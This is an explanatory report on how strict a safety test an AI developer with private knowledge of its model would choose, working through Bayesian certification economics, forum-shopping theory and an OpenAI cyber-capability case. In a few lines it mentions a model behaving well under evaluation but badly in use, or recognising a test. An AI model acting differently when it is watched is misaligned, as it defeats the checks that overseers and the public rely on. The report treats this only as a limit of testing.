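# How strict a safety test should an AI developer choose when it knows more about its model than the tester?

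## What the developer knows and what a safety test can tell others

An AI safety test, or evaluation, checks whether an AI model can do something dangerous or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The results inform the decision whether to release the model. No uniform rules govern this testing, so the company that built the model often has a say in which test it faces.

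A lenient safety test passes nearly every safe model but also many unsafe ones, so customers and regulators learn fairly little from a pass. A strict test stops the unsafe models but also fails some safe ones. A developer who can choose the test therefore has to weigh the chance of passing against the value of a pass.

The theory of how strict a test to choose comes from the economics of certification. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied people who own or sponsor an idea (authors, issuers of securities, backers of a technical standard) and go to a more or less independent certifier to persuade others of its worth. The abstract of the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, gives the basic trade-off: a tougher certifier approves less often, but its approval makes users more likely to adopt what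 it certifies, or willing to pay more for it. Gill and Sgroi (2008), in *Sequential decisions with tests*, studied someone who seeks endorsement from a series of people deciding one after another. Gill and Sgroi (2012), in *The optimal choice of pre-launch reviewer*, studied a firm that has a new product tested in public before launch. These economists wrote about products, standards and reviewers, not AI, so this report adapts their work by treating the firm as the developer and high quality as safety.

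### Private information, and why assurances don't help

In economics, private information is something relevant to a deal that only one side knows. AI developers have a lot of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples, including the data used for training, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's results on internal evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says outside testers get limited and often unverifiable information about a model, and days rather than weeks to evaluate it.

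The theory simplifies the problem by assuming that a model is either safe or unsafe, and that the developer knows which but can't prove it directly. The audience is everyone who sees the test result and acts on it (customers, regulators, the public). They don't know whether the model is safe, and the probability they assign to it being safe before any test is the starting belief, μ.

It is generous to assume that the developer is certain about its model. AI companies told NPR that evaluation science is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. But a developer whose guess is only better than everyone else's still has private information, and the two-level version keeps the arithmetic short.

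The developer of a safe model can't convince others just by announcing that it is safe, because they can't tell whether the claim is true. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar problem with used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for a sound one, so owners of sound cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

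In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell, so the average quality for sale is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

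A developer's unsupported statement that its model is safe would be evidence of safety only if developers of unsafe models made it less often, and nothing in this situation stops them from making it. Used-car buyers ignore similar assurances because they would overpay for defective cars if they believed them, so an honest owner gains nothing by giving one.

If developers could easily and conclusively prove that their models were safe, those with safe models would do so, and the audience would take silence as an admission. Akerlof lists several institutions that help when such proof isn't available. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Licensing and certification replace the seller's word with a third party's judgement. A safety test is a form of certification. It helps because the developer of an unsafe model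 can repeat any claim a safe developer makes in a press release but can't be sure of passing the test.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way when the goods are AI systems. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small lemons market in which participants worked through three tasks, one of them spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could delegate the decision to an AI system chosen from a pool that included some bad ones, the lemons. The researchers varied how common the lemons were and how much participants could see about each system. Without any information about the systems, people used them too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. When the researchers showed an accuracy score, one of the two components of quality, participants avoided lemons at high rates. The gain was large enough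 to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

So a crude, partial signal can be very useful. However, the experiment leaves out the awkward part of the safety-test problem, which is that a developer with a choice of tests helps decide which score people see. In the experiment, the researchers decided that.

### What a pass means

A pass on a safety test means that the tester judges the model safe enough to deploy, not that it is free of risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies increasingly cite external evaluations in this sense, to show governments and other stakeholders that a model is safe enough to deploy.

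A real evaluation may produce scores on many tasks, descriptions of odd behaviour and a list of caveats, but the theory allows only two outcomes, pass and fail. In the working paper behind their 2008 article, Gill and Sgroi (2005) defend this by arguing that even a sophisticated test result quickly shrinks to a binary verdict as it spreads by word of mouth and through written reports. In the working-paper text of the reviewer article, Gill and Sgroi (2011) also quote Randall Calvert's 1985 study of political advice, which describes advice as "a distillation of complex reality into a simple recommendation". Two outcomes also match the developer's final decision, which is often whether to release the model or hold it back.

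An audience that hears only "pass" can't tell whether a model barely passed or passed easily. A detailed report wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings in which researchers tested the model. A model that behaves well in the test but badly in use can pass while being unsafe. How informative a pass is depends heavily on how often that happens.

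### How a result changes a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write s for the share of safe models that pass a given test and u for the share of unsafe models that pass it. The rule then gives:

belief after a pass = μ × s / (μ × s + (1 − μ) × u)

The numerator is the probability that a model is safe and passes, and the denominator is the probability that a model passes, whether or not it is safe. The belief after a fail has the same formula, with the failure rates 1 − s and 1 − u in place of s and u.

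In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hundred developers each have a new model. Thirty of the models are safe and seventy are unsafe. The audience knows these totals but can't tell which model is which, so its starting belief that any given model is safe is 0.3. Every available test has a precision of 0.5, meaning safe models pass it 50 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. The tests differ only in strictness.

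On the most lenient test, all 30 safe models pass, and so do 35 of the 70 unsafe ones. Since 30 of the 65 models that pass are safe, a pass raises the audience's belief that the model is safe from 0.30 to 30/65, or about 0.46. The audience still thinks the model is more likely unsafe than safe. A fail shows that the model is unsafe, because no safe model fails this test.

No unsafe model passes the strictest test, and only 15 of the 30 safe ones do. A pass therefore raises an observer's belief that the model is safe from 0.3 to 1, but a developer with a safe model gets that pass only half the time. Otherwise, its model is one of the 85 that fail, 15 of which are safe, and the observer's belief falls to 15/85, or about 0.18.

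The same two tests do a different job when the audience starts out friendlier. Suppose 70 of the hundred models are safe, for a starting belief of 0.7:

| Starting belief | Test | Chance that a safe model passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Most lenient | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Strictest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | Most lenient | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Strictest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 |

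Passing the strictest test raises the doubtful audience's belief by 0.54 more than passing the most lenient one. For the friendly audience the difference is only 0.18, because a pass on the lenient test is already enough to mostly persuade it. The safe developer takes the same fifty-fifty gamble with either audience.

The same calculation can be done with odds, which some people find easier than probabilities. A starting belief of 0.3 that the model is safe means odds of 3 to 7. When a model passes a test, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the pass rate of safe models divided by that of unsafe ones. Safe models pass the most lenient test twice as often, so a pass doubles the odds to 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13, or 0.46 as before. A developer's statement that "our model is safe" leaves the odds unchanged, because developers of safe and unsafe models are equally likely to say it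 and the ratio is therefore 1.

If the audience reasons correctly, a test leaves its average belief across all hundred models unchanged and only moves trust from unsafe models towards safe ones. In the first case, 65 models end up at 0.46 and 35 at zero, which averages 0.3, the same as before the test. The developer, however, knows whether its own model is safe. On the most lenient test, the developer of a safe model can count on 0.46, while the developer of an unsafe model has an equal chance of 0.46 or zero. That averages 0.23, so the developer of an unsafe model would have been better off without a test, at 0.3.

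This assumes that the audience applies the rule properly, which real audiences may not do. In one version of Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants could see everything relevant about each AI system. They avoided the lemons, but delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% on average compared with delegating everything. The researchers mention risk aversion as a possible reason. A developer may therefore get less than full trust even when the rule gives a belief of 1.

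### Two kinds of reward

How much the developer gains from a higher belief depends on how the audience acts on it, and there are two quite different cases.

Sometimes every increase in customers' trust earns a seller more money. In Gill and Sgroi's (2011) model, a product is worth 1 to a consumer if its quality is high and 0 if it is low, so a consumer who thinks the quality is high with probability 0.46 will pay up to 0.46. An AI developer is in roughly this position when it sets the price of access to its model, or when its market share grows gradually as cautious customers lose their doubts and sign up.

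At other times the reward is permission to deploy the model, which a regulator either grants or refuses. The developer then needs the audience's belief that the model is safe to reach the approval threshold, c, the lowest belief at which the audience accepts deployment. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 for the doubtful audience in the worked example. A pass on the most lenient test raises that audience's belief to 0.46, which is enough for approval. A pass on the strictest test raises it to 1 but brings no further benefit, so a safe developer that chose the strictest test would risk failing it for no gain. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, a pass on the most lenient test is not enough, and of these two tests only the strictest can get the model deployed.

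In Gill and Sgroi's 2008 article, each person in the line either endorses or rejects, on fixed terms. In their 2012 article, the firm can set its price after seeing the test result. The two articles give different advice about how strict a test to choose, which Gill and Sgroi attribute to the price. A firm that can charge more after passing a hard test, and cut its price after failing, has reasons to pick a test that a firm on fixed terms would avoid. A developer that needs a regulator's consent before it can sell anything has to consider both approval and price, and may have to rely on a single test result for both.

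## Strictness and precision of a test

Two numbers describe a pass/fail test. Precision, κ (kappa), is the pass rate of safe models minus the pass rate of unsafe ones. Strictness, τ (tau), is the probability that a safe model fails. A safe model therefore passes with probability 1 − τ, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − τ − κ. Gill and Sgroi, who study reviewers, call precision "expertise" and strictness "toughness". They assume that κ is above zero, so a pass is always evidence that the model is safe. They also assume that the firm can choose how tough its reviewer is, but not how expert.

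A test can fail a safe model (a false fail), which happens with probability τ, or pass an unsafe one (a false pass), which happens with probability 1 − τ − κ. These probabilities add up to 1 − κ, so precision fixes the total rate of error, and strictness determines how much of it comes from failing safe models.

All errors are false passes on the most lenient test and false fails on the strictest. Strictness can't go above 1 − κ, because at that point every unsafe model already fails, and failing any more models would mean failing safe ones, which would lower the precision. The developer therefore has little choice over how strict a very precise test is. If κ is 0.9, strictness can only vary between 0 and 0.1, and if κ is 1, the most lenient and strictest tests are the same.

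The worked example with thirty safe and seventy unsafe models had two tests with a precision of 0.5. This table adds a third test halfway between them. The starting belief, μ, is again 0.3.

| Strictness (τ) | Pass rate of safe models | Pass rate of unsafe models | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

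When a test is stricter, a pass is stronger evidence that the model is safe, and a fail is weaker evidence that it is unsafe. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ − κ), which is 2 on the most lenient test and 3 on the middle one. Moving from the most lenient test to the middle one lowers the pass rates of safe and unsafe models by 25 percentage points each. This removes a quarter of the safe models that used to pass and half of the unsafe ones, so a larger share of the models that still pass are safe.

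A fail multiplies the odds that the model is safe by τ/(τ + κ), which is 0, 1/3 and 1/2 on the three tests. Stricter tests fail more safe models, so the audience has more reason to think that a failed model was safe but unlucky.

Making the test stricter raises the belief after a pass more at the strict end of the range. The first increase in strictness adds 0.10 to that belief, and the second adds 0.44.

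After a fail, the belief that the model is safe is lower if the test is more precise, but higher if the test is stricter. Suppose the middle test keeps its strictness of 0.25 but its precision improves from 0.5 to 0.7. Safe models still pass 75% of the time, while the pass rate of unsafe models falls from 25% to 5%. The belief after a pass rises from 0.56 to 0.87, and the belief after a fail drops from 0.13 to 0.10.

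### What the tester does with inconclusive evidence

A test can become stricter without becoming better or worse at telling safe models from unsafe ones. A working paper from November 2008, an early version of the reviewer article, explains how. In Gill and Sgroi's model, the tester finds clear good evidence, clear bad evidence or nothing conclusive. Good evidence is more likely to come from a good product and bad evidence from a bad one. An inconclusive result is equally likely from both, so the tester learns nothing from it. The test is stricter the less often the tester passes a product after an inconclusive result.

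An example with invented numbers shows why precision stays the same. Suppose 60% of safe models produce clear good evidence, 30% produce inconclusive evidence and 10% produce clear bad evidence. For unsafe models the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. A lenient tester, who passes the inconclusive cases, passes 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. A strict tester, who fails them, passes 60% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. The gap is 50 points for both testers, so both have a precision of 0.5, but strictness is 0.1 for the lenient tester and 0.4 for the strict one. A tester who decides each inconclusive case by coin toss passes 75% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones, the same as the middle test in the table.

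Neither tester reaches the ends of the table, because even clear evidence is sometimes misleading in this example. In the 2008 working paper, Gill and Sgroi assume that no evidence is fully conclusive. In the 2011 text, they no longer model the evidence and let strictness take any value from 0 to 1 − κ, including the extremes at which a pass or a fail is proof. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a pass on an AI safety test is proof only if no unsafe model can ever produce clear good evidence.

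A tester could also fail some models with clear good evidence, but fewer models would pass and a pass would be no more convincing. If the strict tester in the example failed half of these models, 30% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones would pass. The ratio would still be 6 to 1, but a pass would be half as likely and precision would fall to 0.25. Gill and Sgroi show that a firm with a good product wants the tester to pass all clear good evidence and fail all clear bad evidence. The firm's only remaining choice is how the tester treats inconclusive evidence, which is why their analysis needs at least three kinds of evidence.

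The tester in Gill and Sgroi's 2008 article on sequential decisions works in a similar way. It receives two signals, and its strictness is the probability that it fails the model when they conflict. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the two conflict in 42% of cases whether the model is safe or unsafe, so a conflict doesn't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Both signals are good for 49% of safe models and 9% of unsafe ones, and the difference, 0.4, is the test's precision.

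In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about an inconclusive result. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can, without human help, plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

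OpenAI had judged its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the Critical level. The then unreleased GPT-6 Astra did well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI responded much as if Astra had reached that level, tightening security controls and pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

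Treating doubt as a fail makes a test stricter but not more precise. If OpenAI had given Astra the benefit of the doubt, the same evaluations would have produced a pass and would have been just as good at telling dangerous models from others. But a company that fails every doubtful model gives people more reason to believe it when it clears one, and less reason to think that a model it holds back is dangerous.

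OpenAI then looked for better evidence, which is a matter of precision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published about three and a half weeks later, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities. The company was concerned about contamination: the model might have seen the benchmark's material in training, which would make a perfect score weaker evidence of its ability. It therefore built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It also had experts assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold.

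The example fits the theory only loosely, because a fail meant stronger safeguards, not a ban. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It also told the public that the August verdict was based on doubt, which a bare "fail" would not have shown.

### Moving the cut-off on a score

Many evaluations produce a score, and someone has to choose the lowest score that passes. Raising that cut-off also makes a test stricter, but it usually changes the test's precision.

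In this example, safe models score 60 on average on a safety test and unsafe ones score 40. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The starting belief is still 0.3.

| Cut-off | Strictness (τ) | Pass rate of unsafe models | Precision (κ) | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
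| 50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 70 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Precision is highest at a cut-off of 50 and falls in both directions. At 30 almost every model passes, safe or not, and at 70 almost every model fails. As before, a higher cut-off makes a pass stronger evidence that the model is safe and a fail weaker evidence that it is unsafe. But a safe model is much more likely to fail a strict test than it would be if precision were fixed. If precision stayed at 0.68, the strictest test would fail 32% of safe models, and a pass would prove that a model is safe. With this score, a cut-off of 70 fails 84% of safe models, and a pass still leaves a 2% chance that the model is unsafe. A moderate cut-off can therefore be the developer's best choice, even where the strictest or most lenient test would be best under fixed precision.

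Statisticians draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a safety test, the horizontal axis is the pass rate of unsafe models and the vertical axis is the pass rate of safe ones. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that no model passes, to the top right corner, where it is so low that every model passes.

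On the diagonal between those corners, safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so the test is worthless. Precision is the height of the curve above the diagonal. Both ends of the curve lie on the diagonal, so precision shrinks to zero toward each end, however good the test is in the middle.

Tests with the same precision but different strictness lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal. At a precision of 0.5, the strictest test passes no unsafe models and half of the safe ones, which puts it on the left edge of the graph. The most lenient test passes half of the unsafe models and all of the safe ones, which puts it on the top edge. A developer in Gill and Sgroi's theory chooses a point on such a line, while a developer who negotiates over a cut-off moves along a curve.

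The ROC curve of the tester with three kinds of evidence has a straight middle section parallel to the diagonal, which runs from failing every inconclusive case to passing them all. Strictness changes along this section while precision stays constant. Going beyond it would lower precision, because the tester would have to fail models with clear good evidence or pass models with clear bad evidence. How well the theory describes a real test therefore depends on how often the evidence is truly inconclusive. The theory can also be a fair approximation for a score if the choice is between moderate cut-offs. In the worked example, moving the cut-off from 45 to 55 raises strictness from 0.07 to 0.31, while precision stays between 0.62 and 0.68.

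Raising the whole curve takes better evidence, such as more questions or harder tasks, because changing the cut-off only selects a different point on it. If all the variation in scores within each group came from luck with the questions, a test with four times as many independent questions would halve the standard deviation to 5, and precision at a cut-off of 50 would rise from 0.68 to 0.95. Extra questions wouldn't help if the variation had other causes, or if an unsafe model recognised the test and behaved well during it.

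### Do audiences allow for precision?

All the beliefs in these tables are calculated for an audience that knows how precise the test is. An audience that overestimates the precision puts too much trust in a pass. For example, suppose a test has a strictness of 0.25 and a precision of 0.2, but the audience believes the precision is 0.5. After a pass, the audience's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.56. It should rise only to 0.37, because 55% of unsafe models pass this test, not the 25% the audience expects.

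Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, modeled a market in which buyers know that a certificate may be wrong. Two sellers compete, and each knows only the quality of its own product. A seller can pay for a certificate, which shows the true quality with a known probability and otherwise shows a quality drawn at random. If there are only two levels of quality, that probability equals κ.

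When buyers care only about average outcomes, both sellers do better with accurate certificates. Noise can help the sellers by making two equally good products look different, because sellers whose products look the same undercut each other until neither makes a profit. But noise also makes certificates less informative, and with these buyers the sellers always lose more from that than they gain from looking different.

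The result can reverse if buyers are loss-averse, which here means they suffer an extra loss when a product turns out worse than they expected. When certificates are imprecise, a product without one is a gamble, since it may be bad or may be a good product that was wrongly denied a certificate. Loss-averse buyers pay less for gambles, which protects the certified seller's lead. In one of Shapiro and Vu's numerical examples, a precision of 0.5 gives each seller an expected profit of 0.46 before fees, compared with 0.44 when certificates are perfect.

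They tested this on 152 students at a university in Vietnam. In every round, the computer formed new groups of two sellers and two buyers and drew each product's quality at random, from 50 to 100 in some sessions and from 80 to 100 in others. Some sessions had no certificates, some had accurate ones and some had noisy ones with a precision between 0.5 and 0.9, which the buyers could see. Sellers decided whether to buy a certificate and whether to show it. Those who showed none could claim any quality. The sellers then set prices, and a buyer earned the product's quality minus its price. The table gives averages per round, with sellers' profits after certification fees.

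| Range of quality | Certificates | Price asked | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | None | 70.9 | 48.8 | 9.5 |
| 50 to 100 | Accurate | 63.6 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| 50 to 100 | Noisy | 75.3 | 44.8 | 4.5 |
| 80 to 100 | None | 55.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| 80 to 100 | Accurate | 60.3 | 45.8 | 36.2 |
| 80 to 100 | Noisy | 78.7 | 64.1 | 15.3 |

Buyers earned much less when certificates were noisy. Sellers clearly earned more with noisy certificates when the products were similar, but when products varied more widely, the difference in their profits was not statistically significant. Part of the sellers' gain came from lower fees, because they bought fewer certificates when the certificates were noisy. With similar products, however, they also earned more before fees.

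It is less clear whether the buyers allowed for precision. A buyer who applied Bayes' rule would discount a high certificate more when it was less precise. If sellers of all qualities in the wider range bought certificates equally often, a certificate of 100 would mean an expected quality of 97.5 at a precision of 0.9 but only 87.5 at 0.5. Sellers, as expected, bought certificates more often when precision was higher. In the wider range, 32% bought one at a precision of 0.5 and 52% at 0.9.

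Prices in that range barely changed with precision, averaging 73 at 0.5 and between 75 and 77 at the higher levels. Buyers may still have taken precision into account, because correctly discounting noisy certificates lowers the value of high ones and raises that of low ones, which could leave the average price the same. Shapiro and Vu did not observe buyers' beliefs, and buyers' low profits with noisy certificates could come from weaker price competition as well as from too much trust.

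The buyers were at least capable of choosing well. When both sellers showed accurate certificates, buyers made the best choice in 87% of cases in the wider range and 98% in the narrower one. They were also wary of sellers who showed no certificate. When neither seller in the wider range showed one, buyers bought 69% of the time if certificates were accurate and 63% if they were noisy, compared with 79% in the sessions without certificates. By Bayes' rule, withholding a certificate should count less against a seller when certificates are noisy, because a good seller may be hiding an unlucky result. Buyers did not buy more often in the noisy sessions, but they also faced higher prices there.

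In Erlei and colleagues' lemons market, people with full information about the AI systems trusted the good ones too little. The audience for an AI safety test usually knows much less about the test's precision than the participants in either experiment did, so it could err toward too much trust or too little.

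## Whether choosing a strict test shows that a model is safe

The tables so far start from the same belief whichever test the developer takes, which is right only if the audience learns nothing from the choice. This holds in Gill and Sgroi's models, where the audience learns about quality only from the test result. That may be surprising, because volunteering for a hard test seems like a sign of confidence.

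### Why unsafe developers copy safe ones

Here, a "safe developer" means one whose model is safe. If all safe developers took the strictest test and all unsafe ones took the most lenient, the audience would notice the pattern and trust only those who took the strictest test. An unsafe developer would then do better to take the strictest test too. It would certainly fail, but an audience that believes only safe developers take this test would attribute the failure to bad luck and trust the developer anyway. Every unsafe developer would therefore switch, and the choice of test would no longer distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones.

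Economists call a situation an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing their choice and the audience's beliefs fit what developers do. In a separating equilibrium, safe and unsafe developers choose different tests, so the audience can tell them apart before it sees a result. In a pooling equilibrium, they choose the same test. Gill and Sgroi's argument rules out a separating equilibrium, so both kinds of developer take the same test.

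This only works if an unsafe developer can copy a safe one's choice for free. In their model, the firm pays no fee for a test, and failing harms it only by lowering consumers' opinion of it. The unsafe developer must also be able to make every choice that a safe one can, so no tester may turn it away.

Finally, an unsafe developer must do better by copying than by being exposed. Exposure leaves the audience's belief that the model is safe at zero, so copying can't do worse, and it does better if the test can err. A perfect test would make copying pointless because the result would expose the unsafe developer anyway, but Gill and Sgroi assume that no test is perfect.

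Prices don't reveal which firm is unsafe either. In their 2008 working paper, Gill and Sgroi point out that consumers would recognise a bad firm the first time it acted differently from a good one, in its choice of test or in the price it set after the result. The bad firm therefore copies the good one at every step. In the later text, they mention one exception, a set of degenerate equilibria in which the firm never earns anything, so the bad firm has no reason to copy.

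If this is right, a company's announcement that it has submitted its model to a notoriously hard test shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the model is safe until the result is known.

### Which test they both take

Pooling means that all developers make the same choice, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose the starting belief is 0.7 and precision is only 0.25. There is a strange equilibrium in which no developer takes a test and the audience assumes that anyone who asks for one has an unsafe model.

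The audience's trust in every developer is 0.7. If all developers took the most lenient test instead, a pass would raise trust to 0.76. Safe developers would gain because they always pass, while unsafe developers, who pass 75% of the time, would average 0.57. But no safe developer can get this gain by switching alone. If the audience is certain that a developer who switches has an unsafe model, a pass on the lenient test won't change its mind, because most unsafe models pass it too. A pass on the strictest test would convince even this audience, but a safe model passes it only a quarter of the time, so its developer's trust would average 0.25, which is worse than 0.7.

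Gill and Sgroi acknowledge in their working paper that any choice made by good and bad firms alike can be an equilibrium if the audience assumes that a firm that chooses differently is bad. They therefore assume that both types make the choice that is best for the good firm. They find this natural because bad firms want to pass for good ones and not the reverse.

Their later text supports the assumption with a formal rule that keeps only "strongly undefeated" equilibria. Under this rule, when a developer unexpectedly makes a choice that belongs to another equilibrium, the audience considers who would be better off in that equilibrium. In the example, only safe developers would be better off if everyone took the lenient test, so the audience has no reason to think a developer that takes it is less likely to be safe. Safe developers then take the lenient test, and unsafe ones have to take it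 too.

Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, reached the same conclusion in a related model. A sender who knows whether its quality is high or low chooses a test, and a receiver then approves or rejects the sender. Perez-Richet tried three rules for how the receiver interprets an unexpected choice of test, and all three selected the equilibria that are best for the high-quality sender.

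Perez-Richet also describes a weakness in one of these rules, a variant of the undefeated idea, and the example above has it too. If the audience thinks that only a safe developer would take the lenient test, it fully trusts anyone who passes. An unsafe developer would then average 0.75 by copying, which is better than the 0.7 it gets otherwise, so it would copy. But if the audience expects both kinds to take the test, the unsafe developer would average only 0.57 by copying, so it would stay away. Only the safe developer would then take the test, which makes the reasoning circular. Perez-Richet thinks this does little harm, because the safe developer gains from the test at every stage of the circle, and it is hard to find a reasonable belief that would stop the safe developer from taking it.

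This is a fairly good defence, but other reasonable rules can select other equilibria. Under one widely used rule, D1, the audience attributes an unexpected choice to whichever kind of sender would gain from it under a wider range of audience reactions. Perez-Richet gives an example with two tests in which D1 rejects the equilibrium that is best for the high-quality sender and keeps the other one. Under a weaker rule, the intuitive criterion, the audience rules out only senders who couldn't gain from the choice however favourably it reacted. This rule doesn't narrow the possibilities in his model.

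Real audiences may not reason like this. All of these rules require the audience to ask why a developer made a surprising choice and to work out who would benefit from it. If customers instead judge developers by habit, an industry could be stuck with a poor common test for a long time, even though every safe developer would prefer another.

The selection rule matters less when the audience is doubtful and the tester is fairly precise. Perez-Richet shows that if an available test can prove high quality with some probability, the high-quality sender's chance of approval is at least that high in every equilibrium. The same logic applies to average trust. With a starting belief of 0.3 and a precision of 0.5, a developer with a safe model passes the strictest test half the time, and a pass proves the model is safe whatever the audience suspected beforehand. Choosing that test therefore guarantees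 the developer an average trust of at least 0.5. Pooling on the most lenient test would give it only 0.46, so that isn't an equilibrium, even if the audience assumes that any developer who chooses another test has an unsafe model.

### When failing is costly

If failing a test carries a penalty beyond the lost trust, a developer with an unsafe model takes a risk by copying the test choice of a developer with a safe one. The following worked example is not a published result. Suppose a developer loses L if its model fails, where L is measured in units of the value of full trust, and its reward rises in proportion to trust. A developer can also decline to be tested, but then the audience assumes that its model is unsafe and the developer earns nothing.

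Suppose the audience believes that everyone who takes a certain test is safe. If safe models sometimes fail that test, a fail doesn't change the audience's mind, so both kinds of developer get full trust, worth 1, minus the expected cost of failing:

safe developer's payoff = 1 − τ × L

unsafe developer's payoff = 1 − (τ + κ) × L

The test separates safe developers from unsafe ones if the safe developer gets at least zero and the unsafe one gets at most zero. This requires L to be between 1/(τ + κ) and 1/τ. On the strictest test, τ is 1 − κ, so L has to be between 1 and 1/(1 − κ).

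The most lenient test needs a separate calculation because failing it proves the model unsafe, even to an audience that expected it to be safe. A developer with an unsafe model gets full trust with probability 1 − κ and loses L with probability κ, so it avoids this test if L is at least (1 − κ)/κ. L has no upper limit, because a developer with a safe model never fails this test and so never loses L.

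At a precision of 0.25 the conditions are:

| Strictness (τ) | Cost of failing (L) at which the test separates | Safe developer's payoff at the lowest such L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or more | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 to 1.33 | 0.25 |

If L is 1.2, only a test at or near the strict end can separate safe from unsafe developers, so taking a strict test does show that a model is safe. This advantage depends on the tester being imprecise. Once precision is above 0.5, the most lenient test needs a lower L than the strictest one. At a precision of 0.8, an L of 0.25 is enough on the most lenient test, while the strictest still needs at least 1.

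An L of 1 is a large cost for failing. If full trust is worth a billion dollars to a developer, failing the test would have to cost it another billion, on top of anything it loses because people trust it less. The cost could be a fine, a contractual penalty or a long delay, and a regulator could set it to deter unsafe applicants.

Separation on the strictest test also oddly implies that the audience fully trusts a developer that has just failed it. At a precision of 0.25, three quarters of the safe developers fail, and the audience forgives all of them because it believes that an unsafe developer wouldn't have dared to take the test. The result carries no information, and the test only imposes a penalty that unsafe developers would be more likely to incur.

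When the tester is imprecise, an audience can reasonably believe that a model is safe even after it fails the strictest test. Suppose one in a hundred developers taking that test has an unsafe model, perhaps because it misjudged its chances. About 74 of the 99 safe models fail, and so does the unsafe one, so an audience that sees a fail should still be almost 99% confident that the model is safe. At a precision of 0.9, only about 10 of the 99 safe models fail, so the audience's confidence after a fail should drop to about 91%. Even so, it is hard to imagine a regulator approving a model because its developer chose a hard test and failed it.

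The result is also fragile because it depends on unsafe developers being able to avoid testing altogether. If everyone had to take some test, the best an unsafe developer could do to avoid failing would be to take the most lenient one, which it would still fail with probability κ. It would therefore be harder to deter from taking the strictest test. That test would separate safe developers from unsafe ones only if L were exactly 1/(1 − κ), and the safe developer would then be left with nothing.

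Safe developers also have little reason to want this kind of separation. Suppose the starting belief is 0.3, the precision is 0.25 and L is 1. A safe developer that separates by choosing the strictest test gets full trust but loses 0.75 on average from fails, which leaves 0.25. If everyone took the most lenient test instead, the safe developer would always pass, get a trust of 0.36 and lose nothing. Unsafe developers would barely gain from taking part. When L is higher, some unsafe developers drop out, which makes a pass on the lenient test more convincing, and the safe developer loses more on the strictest test.

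So if safe developers effectively choose the equilibrium, as Gill and Sgroi assume, they won't choose to separate on the strictest test. D1 also rules out this separation. At an L of 1, a safe developer would gain by switching to the lenient test if passing it brought trust above 0.25, but an unsafe one would need trust above 0.33. The audience should therefore attribute the switch to a safe developer, which makes switching attractive. The same holds at every precision below 1, wherever separation on the strictest test is possible.

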